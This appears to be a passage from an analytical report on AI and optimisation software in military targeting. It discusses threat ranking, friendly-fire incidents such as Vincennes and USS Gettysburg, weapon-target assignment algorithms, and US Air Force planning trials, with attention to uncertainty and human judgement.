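An AI agent trained by reinforcement learning has also flown a real fighter. The German company Helsing trained the agent, Centaur, by having it fight copies of itself. An agent is a program that chooses a series of actions towards a goal. In May and June 2025, Centaur flew a Gripen E, made by the Swedish company Saab, in practice for combat beyond visual range. According to Saab (2025), Centaur was given control of the aircraft, carried out complex manoeuvres and "cued the pilot to fire". Helsing (2025) describes these cues as fire commands. A safety pilot could take back control at any time, according to the company announcement carried in Defence Leaders' *Helsing AI Takes Flight In Company's First Autonomous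 Control*.

Saab adds that the team varied the starting distance, speed and angle, and sometimes cut off the data from command and control. The companies count three flights, but Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies* (2025) reports that the first two were "conducted via a simulator" and that only the third put Centaur against a real, human-flown Gripen D.

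Centaur advised on when to shoot, which is harder in the air than on paper because both aircraft keep moving. It faced only one opponent, so it did not have to pick the most dangerous of several tracks, and everyone knew that the other Gripen was playing the enemy. The flights are evidence that a learned agent can fly a fighter and time a simulated shot, but they provide little evidence about threat ranking and none about distinguishing hostile aircraft from friendly ones.

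### How a small change reorders the list

However the software arrives at its estimates, it has to combine them into an order. A common way is to multiply the chance that a track is hostile by the damage it could do, which gives the expected damage if the crew ignores it. The following numbers are invented:

| Track | Chance of being hostile | Possible damage | Expected damage | Expected damage if A's chance is 0.6 |
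|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 10 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| B | 0.9 | 6 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| C | 0.95 | 2 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

Track B ranks first initially. Track A overtakes it if a new report raises A's chance of being hostile from 0.5 to 0.6, or to anything above 0.54, even though A's speed, weapons and position haven't changed. Track C is the most likely to be hostile, but it stays last even if the crew becomes certain it is hostile, because its expected damage cannot exceed 2.

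An error in the possible damage can have the same effect. If A's possible damage is 11 instead of 10, its expected damage is 5.5 and it overtakes B without any new report. The top two threats are nearly tied, which a numbered list doesn't show.

The formula also leaves out time. If B will arrive in one minute and A in ten, the crew should deal with B first and use the other nine minutes to find out more about A. Software can account for arrival time by giving extra weight to tracks that will arrive soon, or by ranking only the tracks the crew must act on now.

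The crew should not necessarily shoot at the track at the top of the list. Suppose shooting down a friendly or civilian aircraft counts as 20 on the same scale as the damage. A has a 0.6 chance of being hostile, so firing at it carries an expected harm of 0.4 × 20, or 8, compared with 6.0 for holding fire. For B, the expected harm is 2 for firing and 5.4 for holding fire. If every shot works and these are the only harms, the crew should shoot at B and keep investigating A, even though A ranks higher. Firing at A becomes less harmful than holding fire only when the chance that it is hostile exceeds two thirds.

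### Should the screen show uncertainty?

If the software can only estimate A's chance of being hostile as between 0.4 and 0.7, A's expected damage is between 4 and 7. If B's chance is between 0.85 and 0.95, its expected damage is between 5.1 and 5.7, which falls inside A's range, so this evidence doesn't settle which should rank higher. A display that marked the two as tied and gave A's missing IFF reply as the reason would help the crew see that they should use the next ten seconds to identify A.

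The argument against showing ranges and confidence scores is that a crew in a fight already has too much to read. An officer can't tell what to do from a range of 0.4 to 0.7, and may stop looking at the ranges if they are wide on every track. A confidence score can also mislead if the model is badly calibrated, as with the overconfident missile detector that General Simpson described.

A sensible compromise is to keep the list short and show doubt only where it could change the order or the decision to fire. Showing the cause of the doubt, such as an IFF reply that is 40 seconds old, would also help, because a crew can act on a cause more easily than on a decimal. These are judgements based on how the calculation works and would need trials with real crews under time pressure.

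The Pentagon has at least begun to ask for such scores. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military, requested software for a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine". Military Times reports that the software should combine video, satellite images, radar and intelligence reports into "confidence-scored alerts" about space and missile threats. It must display results within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two. The unit also wants the alerts to work with an analyst in the loop, with a person only supervising, or in automated workflows.

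In five seconds, an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second covers 1.25 kilometres, and a ballistic missile travelling at 3 kilometres per second covers 15 kilometres. The time limit therefore matters more for missiles than for most aircraft. In the request, the Pentagon also asks for significantly better accuracy than existing systems provide, and acknowledges that current tools struggle to separate objects that fly close together. The request describes what the Pentagon wants to buy, and isn't evidence that anyone can supply it. In the shootdowns that official inquiries have examined, a five-second delay was not the main problem.

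### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both civil and military aircraft. The ship shot it down about seven minutes after take-off, killing all 290 people on board.

Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that links a long-range radar to computers, displays and missiles. In his review of the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that its sensor data were accurate. He also pointed out that nobody had advertised it as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, which remained the crew's job.

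The crew first labelled the aircraft "unidentified assumed hostile". A sailor then reported a military IFF code that the ship's intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and the label changed to F-14. The airliner was not sending that code. The sailor's equipment did not follow a moving target automatically, and he had set it to the airfield area, so it may have picked up another aircraft there. One officer suggested the track might be a commercial flight, but no one else in the ship's combat information centre disputed the F-14 label.

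The second mistake was about altitude. When the aircraft was between 15 and 12 miles away, a crew member began to report that it was descending, as an attacker might. It was above 13,000 feet when the ship fired, higher than the 11,000 feet he thought it had reached before descending. Three others supported him, but their agreement added evidence only if they had reached that conclusion independently, which the investigators could not determine.

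The captain had less than five minutes to act after learning of the possible threat, and only 20 to 30 seconds between the first report of a descent and his decision to fire. The crew had attached the wrong identification code to the airliner and misread its altitude in their reports. Given those errors, the ranking was reasonable, since a fighter closing at five or six miles a minute belongs at the top of the list.

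The chairman argued that neither error was critical. Even without the F-14 label, he wrote, the captain would have had to treat a possibly hostile aircraft the same way, and this one was heading for the ship and had not answered repeated warnings. This may be a fair account of the captain's position under his orders. But on that account, a better identification would have saved the airliner only if it had ruled out a hostile aircraft. In the terms of the earlier example, such a policy puts very little weight on the harm of a wrong shot.

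He did recommend that the Navy consider showing on the large screen whether a track was ascending or descending, and that the displays separate crucial information from the rest. Aegis had the right altitude figures, but people had to work out the trend from them during a gun battle.

### Patriot batteries in 2003

The Vincennes crew misidentified the aircraft themselves, but in the 2003 invasion of Iraq the software of a US Army Patriot missile battery made the error. On the night of 22 to 23 March, the battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members.

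The battery's screen showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming directly towards the battery. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, three minutes passed between that classification and the Tornado's destruction, including the Patriot missile's flight. Caplin (2004), the British defence minister who announced the inquiry's findings, said the battery had followed its self-defence rules of engagement.

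The software had applied its rules correctly too. The inquiry found that specialists had made the classification criteria very broad to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world, and a Tornado coming in to land fit them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have. As with the rare launchers in the detection example, most objects that match such broad criteria will be something else, in this case friendly aircraft.

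A working IFF reply should have prevented the mistake. But according to FlightGlobal (2004), the Tornado's IFF had failed, probably from a loss of power, though it appeared normal to the crew. FlightGlobal also reported that vital parts of the battery's communications equipment were still on their way to the Gulf, so the battery was working on its own, which the military calls autonomous mode. Its newly trained operators still made the decision to fire.

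The UK Ministry of Defence lists the criteria, the rules of engagement, the firing doctrine, crew training, autonomous operation and IFF procedures among the contributory factors. The Independent's *'Friendly fire' protection failed in shot-down Tornado* quotes the official finding that the rules were "not sufficiently robust" to protect a friendly aircraft without working IFF. So identification failed first. The software labelled the Tornado as a missile aimed at the battery, and any sound ranking would then have put it first. The people who might have caught the error had little experience and few independent sources to check it against.

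A Patriot also killed the US Navy pilot Nathan White as he returned to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk during the same war. The Register (2004) reported both incidents and described the troops in the Tornado case as inexperienced and heavily reliant on technology for their decisions. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, is one explanation, but the inquiry's list suggests that the Tornado battery's crew also lacked the means to check.

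### USS Gettysburg

More than twenty years later, another Aegis cruiser fired on its own side's aircraft. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, local time, USS Gettysburg was in the Red Sea protecting the carrier Harry S. Truman from the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen that had been firing drones and missiles at American ships. The cruiser fired two missiles within about a minute at two F/A-18 fighters returning to the carrier. The first crew ejected just before the missile hit their aircraft. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target.

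Gettysburg's system had tagged the two jets as "unknown" instead of "friendly", according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), and the crew believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship then identified the first jet as an anti-ship cruise missile. Neither account gives the time the captain had between that identification and the launch.

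The ship had less information than usual. Its IFF had been failing intermittently for weeks, sometimes showing old replies and sometimes not matching replies to tracks, and the sailors on watch did not know about the fault. Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been out for about three hours that evening. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land.

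A fault in the identification equipment can greatly change the probability that a silent track is hostile. Suppose, with invented figures, that one track in ten is hostile and the rest are friendly, that hostile tracks never answer, and that friendly aircraft answer 98 percent of the time when the equipment works. A silent track then has about an 85 percent chance of being hostile. If a fault cuts the friendly answer rate to 50 percent, that chance falls to about 18 percent. A crew unaware of the fault will still assume 85 percent, and the ranking example shows that far smaller errors can move a track to the top.

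Identification therefore failed first, partly because of the equipment. But other people had information that could have corrected the mistake. At 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time, the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly tracks where the ship had identified a missile. Someone then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the watch did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes, Air Force Times reports. The investigators concluded that the captain's decision was wrong given all the information available to him, that he had lost track of the situation, and that his team could not help him understand it again.

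Official accounts differ on how much the equipment was to blame. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames too little joint training, too little challenge from the cruiser's crew and a lack of cohesion in the group, and does not mention IFF or Link 16. Joint training had indeed been limited, since Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group. But a senior officer told reporters, including The War Zone, that the IFF problem affected other ships besides the cruiser, and the Navy has since spent over $55 million correcting Aegis faults. A better-trained crew might have held fire, but its screen still could not have reliably shown which aircraft were friendly.

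### The F-15Es over Kuwait

The most recent case is also the least explained, although the losses and their general cause are well established. At about 7 a.m. local time on 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members ejected safely. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) states that Kuwaiti air defences shot them down by mistake and that Kuwait acknowledged the incident. Valduga reported in September, in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026), that figures from the US Congressional Research Service also list the three aircraft as lost to friendly fire.

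The shooter's identity is less certain. Unnamed sources told Air & Space Forces Magazine that at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was probably responsible. Ryan, in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that a single F/A-18 may have launched three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. Reuters could not verify the Journal's account, according to the Greek news report *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ* from Zougla. Central Command declined to comment on the Kuwaiti jet because the investigation was still open.

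The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026) cites one of the Journal's sources, who said that Kuwaiti forces were already on edge when their radar detected jets flying towards them. The morning before, a drone that no sensor had reported had killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba. After an attack like that, people reasonably think the next unknown track is more likely to be hostile, which makes friendly aircraft more likely to top the threat list. That would fit the source's account, but it is still unknown what the pilot's display showed, how long he had, and whether any software ranked the tracks for him.

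## Matching weapons and aircraft to targets

After staff rank the targets or threats, they must decide what to send against each. Weapon-target assignment is the problem of assigning a limited set of weapons to targets to achieve the greatest expected effect. The top-ranked target does not always need the best weapon. If an ordinary bomb will probably destroy it, the best weapon may be more useful against another target.

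### The standard formula

Operations research, the mathematical study of how to use limited resources, has dealt with this problem since the 1950s. Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues (2003), in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem*, give the usual version, in which planners look for the plan that minimises:

Σ_j V_j Π_i (1 − p_ij)^x_ij

V_j is the value of target j, p_ij is the chance that one weapon of type i destroys it, and x_ij is the number of weapons of that type the plan sends against it. The target survives one such weapon with a chance of 1 − p_ij, and all of them with a chance of (1 − p_ij)^x_ij. Π_i multiplies these chances over all weapon types, and Σ_j adds up the results for all targets. The total is the enemy value expected to survive the attack. Each x_ij must be a whole number, and the plan can't use more weapons of any type than the force has.

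The multiplication assumes that weapons fail independently. Under that assumption, two weapons that each succeed 80 percent of the time have a 96 percent chance of destroying a target. But if bad coordinates are the only possible cause of failure and both weapons use the same coordinates, both will hit or both will miss, and the chance stays at 80 percent.

### Two weapons and two targets

Suppose an air force wants to destroy a missile launcher worth 10 and a radar worth 8. Weapon a has a 0.9 chance of destroying the launcher and a 0.8 chance of destroying the radar. Weapon b has a 0.8 chance against the launcher but only 0.2 against the radar.

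A planner who takes the best single match first will send weapon a to the launcher, which destroys an expected value of 9. Sending b to the radar adds 1.6, for a total of 10.6. Sending a to the radar and b to the launcher instead destroys an expected 6.4 + 8, or 14.4, and reduces the expected surviving value from 7.4 to 3.6. The launcher gets the worse weapon even though it ranks first, because b is nearly as effective as a against the launcher but far less effective against the radar.

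Now suppose there is cloud over the radar. Weapon a needs a clear view, so its chance there drops from 0.8 to 0.2, while b is unaffected. If both weapons must be used, there are four possible plans:

| Plan | Expected value destroyed, clear sky | Expected value destroyed, cloud over the radar |
|---|---|---|
| a to the launcher, b to the radar | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| a to the radar, b to the launcher | 14.4 | 9.6 |
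| Both to the launcher | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Both to the radar | 6.7 | 2.9 |

Without data on the cloud, the software will still recommend the second plan and predict 14.4. The air force will get 9.6, less than the 10.6 from taking the best match first. That simple method didn't account for the cloud either and avoided it only by chance. With the weather report, the software would have picked the 10.6 plan. The forecast wouldn't have to be precise, since sending a to the radar remains the better plan as long as a's chance there is above about one third. A US Air Force trial of planning software showed that missing weather data is also a problem in practice.

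### Why large cases are hard

A person can compare four plans, but there are about 10^26 ways to assign 20 different weapons to 20 targets. A computer that checked a billion plans a second would need more than three billion years to check them all.

A problem with many possible plans can still be easy to solve. If each target can receive at most one weapon, every pairing adds a fixed amount to the total, and the Hungarian method finds the best plan without checking them all. According to *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025), a paper on weapon assignment with large language models, the method's computing time grows with the cube of the number of weapons or targets, so doubling that number makes it take about eight times as long. The method needs all the data in one place, or identical data on every interceptor.

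The problem is hard because several weapons can be sent to one target. Weapon a alone destroys an expected 9 at the launcher and weapon b alone destroys 8, but together they destroy 9.8, not 17. The worth of each weapon depends on where the others go, so the software can't score pairings one by one and add them up. Ahuja and colleagues credit Lloyd and Witsenhausen with proving in 1986 that the general problem is NP-complete. No known method solves every case exactly without the computing time growing extremely fast as the problem gets larger.

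That result applies to the worst cases, and researchers have become much better at solving typical ones. In a common approach called branch and bound, a program splits the plans into groups and calculates the most that any plan in each group could achieve. Once it has found the plan worth 14.4, it can discard every plan that sends both weapons to the radar, because the radar is worth only 8. On large problems, this can eliminate a huge number of plans. In 2003, according to Ahuja and colleagues, no existing exact method could handle even 20 weapons and 20 targets. Their own method solved problems with up to 80 of each.

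In *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut*, Bertsimas and Paskov (2025) report a method that scales to 10,000 weapons and 10,000 targets on a laptop, and that solves exactly, in seconds, problems that used to take hours. An air force will rarely have 10,000 weapons to assign at once, so size is no longer much of an obstacle in the static version of the problem, where all targets and chances of success are known and all weapons are fired together. It is harder to deal with targets that appear later and with inaccurate input data.

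### Quick methods and where they get stuck

Taking the best match first, known in the literature as maximum marginal return, is a heuristic, meaning a method that finds a good plan quickly but doesn't guarantee the best one. At each step the program assigns whichever weapon would add the most, given the assignments it has already made. This method often comes close to the best plan in large problems, but in the example it achieves only 74 percent of what is possible.

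To improve that plan, the planner has to swap the targets of a and b in one step, which raises the total from 10.6 to 14.4. Moving only one weapon lowers the total, to 6.7 if a joins b on the radar or to 9.8 if b joins a on the launcher. Ahuja and colleagues built a search that tries such swaps, including long chains in which many weapons change targets together. They report almost optimal plans for up to 200 weapons and 200 targets within a few seconds on 2003 computers.

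*Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the weapons are spread over many drones or batteries with no central computer, and that every radio message may give away a position. Each unit works out how much it could improve the current plan by reassigning one of its own weapons, and sends the others a list of bids. All units then sort the combined list in the same order, accept the best bid, delete any other bid that involves the same weapon or the same targets, and repeat with the next best. The paper proves that the gains from the remaining bids add up, so the units can accept many of them after one exchange of messages.

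In simulations, the method found better plans than two earlier methods and used less communication. But it stops when no single change improves the plan, so in the example it would end at 10.6. It also waits for bids from every unit before deciding, so a drone that has been shot down could hold up the others unless the designers add a time limit.

Evolutionary algorithms, another family of heuristics, keep a large set of plans, combine parts of the better ones, make random changes and repeat. They suit problems with two aims, such as destroying as much as possible while using few weapons. *Fully Tensorized GPU-accelerated Multi-population Evolutionary Algorithm for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2025) treats weapon assignment this way and describes it as typically needing an answer within a few seconds.

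With two aims there is usually no single best plan. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) therefore looks for the whole curve of plans where destroying more would require spending more. In the example, if the two weapons cost the same, the values on the curve are 0 with no weapons, 9 with one and 14.4 with two. A commander can then decide whether the extra 5.4 is worth a second weapon. The best plan with one weapon sends weapon a to the launcher, while the best plan with two sends it to the radar. A commander who has already fired weapon a at the launcher therefore can't reach 14.4 when weapon b becomes available.

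### Holding weapons back

In the dynamic version of the problem, forces fire some weapons and see the results before deciding what to do next. Suppose a ship has two interceptors that each stop a missile 70 percent of the time. If it fires both at once, it stops the missile 91 percent of the time. If it fires one and then fires the other only after a miss, the chance is still 91 percent, but it uses an average of 1.3 interceptors instead of two. This saving depends on having time for a second shot and on seeing correctly whether the first one worked.

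The interceptors saved are available for later attackers. Sometimes holding fire is better. Suppose the ship has one interceptor left, with an 80 percent chance of success, and a drone that could do 5 units of damage is approaching. Firing prevents an expected 4 units. If there is a 60 percent chance that a missile able to do 10 units of damage will arrive before the ship can reload, holding the interceptor prevents an expected 4.8. At 40 percent, holding it prevents only 3.2, and the ship should fire. Software can make this calculation instantly, but the answer depends on a forecast of what the enemy will do next, which is much less certain than the interceptor's performance.

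Another way to hold weapons back is to send them in a second wave behind the first. *Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cooperative Dynamic Weapon-Target Assignment in a Multiagent Engagement* (Merkulov, Iceland and colleagues, 2025) simulates this with interceptors. The first wave attacks targets chosen in advance, and the second attacks whatever survives.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback*, study how to divide a fixed number of shots in each round when the defender learns which threats are gone only at the end of the round. They compare three aims: clearing all threats as fast as possible, maximizing the chance of clearing them by a deadline, and wasting as few shots as possible on threats already destroyed. Spreading shots evenly, regardless of how hard each threat is to stop, is optimal for all three aims when the threats are equally hard to stop.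 It is also optimal when the defender has only two shots a round. If firepower grows in proportion to the number of threats, even spreading clears them at most a fixed number of rounds later than the best policy.

Even spreading is useful for a crew that doesn't know what is coming at it, because it doesn't depend on estimates of difficulty that could be wrong. When the estimates are good, simple rules that use them do better, and Chen and colleagues found these rules close to optimal in their numerical tests. But their model makes the defender fire every available shot in every round, so it doesn't cover when to save interceptors for later.

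The paper also deliberately departs from the standard formula, which maximises the expected value destroyed, because that is the wrong goal if one missile getting through would sink the ship. Suppose two equally dangerous missiles approach a ship that has two shots, and each shot has a 0.6 chance of stopping the first missile or a 0.2 chance of stopping the second. The standard formula would fire both shots at the first missile, because that stops an expected 0.84 missiles, against 0.8 for firing one at each. But this always lets the second missile through and loses the ship, while firing one shot at each missile stops both 12 percent of the time.

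### What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning does most of its computing before the fight, while the program trains in a simulator, and it can account for things the standard formula leaves out. In *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense*, Palmas (2025) simulated 50 drones flying at three protected zones defended by four fixed weapons. Each weapon needs time to turn towards a new drone and half a second to recharge, so a choice that looks best now can leave the weapon pointing the wrong way a moment later. After training for 80 million steps, the program allowed less damage on average than a set of handwritten rules over hundreds of simulated attacks.

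That is reasonable evidence that learning can beat simple rules such as "shoot the closest drone", but the comparison didn't include a good optimiser, so it doesn't show whether learning would beat one. The simulated drones also followed fixed paths, whereas a real enemy would adapt to the defence between attacks.

Almost all the evidence for such programs comes from simulators. *Reinforcement Learning for decision support in defense and security* (Schadd, Berman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 applications meant to help military decision-makers, from maintenance schedules to air attack plans. It classed 14 as theoretical and six as proofs of concept. Nobody had tested any in the field, and more than half had no empirical evaluation. The review comes from a NATO research group that did not include the United States, and it leaves out classified work, so some militaries may be further along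 than it suggests.

Schadd and colleagues also describe a study by RAND, an American research organisation, on using reinforcement learning in the air tasking cycle. RAND considered one program for the entire cycle but recommended a specialised program for each step. An air force could then introduce the programs gradually and compare each with the software it already uses.

### What a real recommendation has to respect

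The standard formula treats weapons as if they could go anywhere at any time. Real ones hang under aircraft. If a and b are on the same jet and the radar is 400 kilometres from the launcher, the 14.4 plan may be impossible, or may take so long that the launcher has left. Ahuja and colleagues call their formula a simplified version and suggest extra limits, such as a minimum or maximum number of weapons per target. Mammadov and colleagues list models by other researchers that add arrival times, attack windows and routes for armed drones. A recommendation that a commander could use has to cover at least these:

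| Constraint | Effect on the calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel | Rules out a pairing | The jet can reach the target but not a tanker afterwards |
| Flight time | Rules out a pairing or lowers the chance of success | The launcher will be exposed for 15 minutes and the jet is 20 minutes away |
| Weather | Lowers the chance of success for some weapons | Cloud hides the target from a laser |
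| Munition stocks | Caps the number of weapons | The unit has six missiles and expects no more for four days |
| Airspace | Lengthens the route or closes it | Friendly artillery is firing through the area |
| Rules of engagement | Rule out a pairing or hold it until someone approves | Only the air commander may authorise a strike at that location |

Maven's display of strike options by time, distance and fuel, for example, covers only part of this list.

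Engineers can build a constraint in as an absolute limit or as a penalty. A penalty makes sense for a longer flight, which a good enough result can outweigh, but not for a legal prohibition. Suppose the rules of engagement forbid an attack on the launcher, and the software only subtracts 5 points for breaking them. It will still recommend sending weapon a to the radar and weapon b to the launcher, because that plan scores 14.4 minus 5, or 9.4, while the best permitted plan, with both weapons on the radar, scores 6.7. The program should remove forbidden pairings before calculating.

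Civilian harm needs the same care because the standard formula has no term for it. Mammadov and colleagues write that advanced assignment algorithms minimise collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and their property, but their own method minimises only surviving target value and the cost of the weapons. The calculation would be the same if the launcher stood next to a block of flats. The optimiser will account for such harm only if someone adds a limit on it or a penalty for it.

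The formula also assumes that each target is correctly identified in the record. If a target labeled "launcher" has only a 45 percent chance of being a launcher and not a decoy, its expected value is 4.5, but software that receives only the label will use 10.

### Who sets the values

All these methods take the values V_j as given. None provides a way to calculate that a launcher is worth 10 and a radar 8. Palmas, for instance, gave the three protected zones values of 2, 5 and 10, so a drone hitting the most valuable zone counts five times as much as the same drone hitting the least valuable one, and the program learned to defend the zones accordingly. That is fine for a simulation, but in a war somebody has to decide which zone gets less protection when people may be living in all three.

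Numerical target values also carry more information than the joint force commander's approved list, which ranks targets but doesn't show how much more one matters than the next. Suppose a force has one missile, with a 0.5 chance of success against its top target and a 0.8 chance against the next. If the targets are worth 10 and 8, the missile should go to the lower-ranked target, for an expected value of 6.4 instead of 5. If they are worth 10 and 5, it should go to the top one. The ranking is the same in both cases, so whoever turns the commander's list into numbers, whether a staff officer or a software engineer who picked a default scale, can change which target the force attacks.

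Target values also depend on the aim of the campaign. A radar that bombers have to pass tomorrow matters a great deal, but it hardly matters if the commander has called off the raid. Some targets have value only in combination. If an army can cross a river by either of two bridges, for example, destroying only one may achieve nothing. The standard formula can't express this because it adds up separate values.

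A commander can't put a number on hundreds of targets a day, which is the argument for leaving values to software. A reasonable alternative is for the commander to set values for types of target and for staff to adjust the exceptions. Schadd and colleagues mention Dutch research that goes further and translates a commander's intent, given in ordinary language, into a function that a computer can maximise. A genetic algorithm then searches for courses of action that score well on it. This could save a lot of time, but the commander still needs a way to tell whether the translation is right, which is hard to do from a list of weights.

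Data cannot determine the values, because they express what the commander is willing to give up. This is clearest when a program combines several aims into one score. Schadd and colleagues give the example of defending an important bridge while limiting the number of soldiers lost. In all 20 of the applications they reviewed, the program either had a single aim or merged several into a weighted sum. A weighted sum for the bridge would include a number for how many soldiers the bridge is worth. An engineer can supply that number, and the software will run equally well with any value, but the officer responsible for the soldiers should choose it.

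The choice of method affects how easily a commander can change such a number later. An optimiser can calculate a new plan as soon as someone enters a new value. In Palmas's program, the values of the zones are built into the rewards it trained on, so they can't be entered as an input. If the wounded were moved to the least valuable zone during an attack and the commander decided that it now mattered most, the program would keep defending the zones according to the old priorities until engineers retrained it.

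Software can also report how far a value would have to move before the plan changed. In the example with weapons a and b, sending a to the radar is the best plan for any value of the radar between 2.25 and 200, so it makes no difference whether the radar is worth 7 or 8. If the force has only weapon a, the best plan switches from the launcher to the radar once the radar is worth more than 11.25. A commander who thinks the launcher and radar are about equally important should consider carefully whether the radar's value is above 11.25 before approving the strike.

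## Generating mission plans: the US Air Force trials

After matching a missile to a launcher, staff still have to work out what route the aircraft will take, who will protect it and where it will refuel. A course of action is a candidate plan that settles these questions, and staff usually draft several so that the commander has a choice. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the US Air Force team that tests planning software, gives the example of a bomber that could approach its target from several directions. He told Henley, an Air Force public affairs writer, for the article *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that each direction has its own risks and needs different support, such as refuelling, reconnaissance or attacks on air defences.

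A course of action is viable if the force could carry it out with the aircraft, fuel, weapons and time it has. It is tactically valid if it would be a sensible way to do what the commander wants. For example, hitting the launcher at noon is not viable if the jets cannot arrive before one o'clock. A plan that gets them there on time by flying past three missile batteries without jamming may be viable, but few commanders would call it valid. The Air Force reports the two qualities together as a single percentage, and its public accounts do not give the criteria its evaluators used.

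### What a plan adds to a match

*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes what planners have to add once they have chosen a weapon and an aircraft. The strike aircraft may need fighters to escort them, other aircraft to jam enemy radars, a drone to watch the target and a rescue team on call. Planners call this group a force package. All of its aircraft need tankers, radio frequencies and someone to direct them. Often the best match is not available for every target, so planners have to revise earlier choices.

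A small detail can make a plan unworkable. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco imagine a target that requires four long-range cruise missiles. A squadron has two F-35s that can carry two each, and two pilots are free to fly them. The plan works only if both pilots are currently qualified to use that missile, and the squadron may hold the only record of their qualifications.

A plan is hard to repair after losing a base because each part depends on the timing of the others. Suppose two fighters are due to strike at 14:00. A tanker will meet them at 13:20, and another aircraft will jam enemy radar from 13:45 to 14:15. At noon a missile closes the tanker's base. The nearest other tanker can reach the meeting point at 14:00, so the strike moves to 14:40, by which time the jamming aircraft has left. Planners can find another jammer, send the fighters on a longer route around the radar or cancel the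 strike. The first two choices may take an aircraft or fuel from another mission, which must then be replanned too.

A plan with many parts is also easy to get wrong. If all ten parts of a plan must be right and staff get each one right 95 percent of the time, only about 60 percent of their plans will work.

### How optimisers and language models draft plans

An optimiser drafts a plan by calculation, as it does when matching weapons to targets. For a full plan, engineers add departure times, tankers and routes to the data and limits it works from. If the fuel figures are right, it will never send a jet further than its fuel allows. But it can't account for anything the engineers left out.

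A large language model drafts a plan by generating text piece by piece, each a likely continuation of the instructions and the text so far. It can therefore work directly from a commander's written intent, which an optimiser cannot use until someone turns it into numbers. This process does not check whether the plan's fuel figures are correct or whether any tanker it mentions exists. A fluent statement that is false or has no basis in the source material is called a hallucination.

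One remedy is to make the model answer from documents that people have already checked. *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch, 2026) describes such a system for the Brazilian Air Force. The system runs on a laptop without a network connection. It cuts the manuals into overlapping passages. When an analyst asks a question, it finds the 20 passages closest in meaning, rescores them against the question and gives the best five to the language model with an instruction to cite its sources.

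The researchers gave this system and four image analysts the same ten multiple-choice questions about a manual on radars and antennas. The system got eight right, the same as the human score, and took 7.1 minutes against an average of 26.5 for the analysts. That speed is useful for looking things up, but the test was very small and did not involve drafting a plan. The system also got two questions wrong even with the manual available. A plan can also fail when every fact it cites is correct, for example because the tanker and the jammer are free at different times.

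A sensible design would use a language model to turn written guidance into tables, an optimiser to calculate the plan, and a separate program to check every limit before a person saw the result. The methods the companies used in the American trials are mostly unknown, because the Air Force has kept the companies anonymous and its articles contain little detail about the software. The trials therefore cannot show whether language models or optimisers make better planners.

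### The decision model behind the trials

Since 2022 the Air Force has been developing the Transformational Model for Decision Advantage, which is better understood as a detailed chart of who makes which command decisions and what information they need than as AI. Developers write software to fit the chart. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* treats the model itself as AI. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*, the chart has 52 decisions in four areas: battle command, planning, analysis and management. Battle management, the part done during the fight, accounts for 13 of them.

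The trials have concentrated on three of the 13:

| Name in the model | Decision | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perceive actionable entity | Which actions are possible, permissible and desirable | Strike the launcher, or keep watching it |
| Match effectors | Which weapon or other means suits the chosen action | A cruise missile ranks above a guided bomb |
| Generate battle courses of action | What else the match needs, and when | Add a tanker, a jammer and a route |

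Colonel Jonathan Zall, who developed the model, argues in Brown's *Air Force plans to add 'science' to the 'art' of war* that calling battle management an art ends a conversation to which science could contribute. Breaking the work into separate decisions makes it possible to measure each one and buy software for it, but each step depends on the one before. If the first tool wrongly recommends a strike, the second can still choose a suitable weapon for it and the third can still write a sound plan to carry it out.

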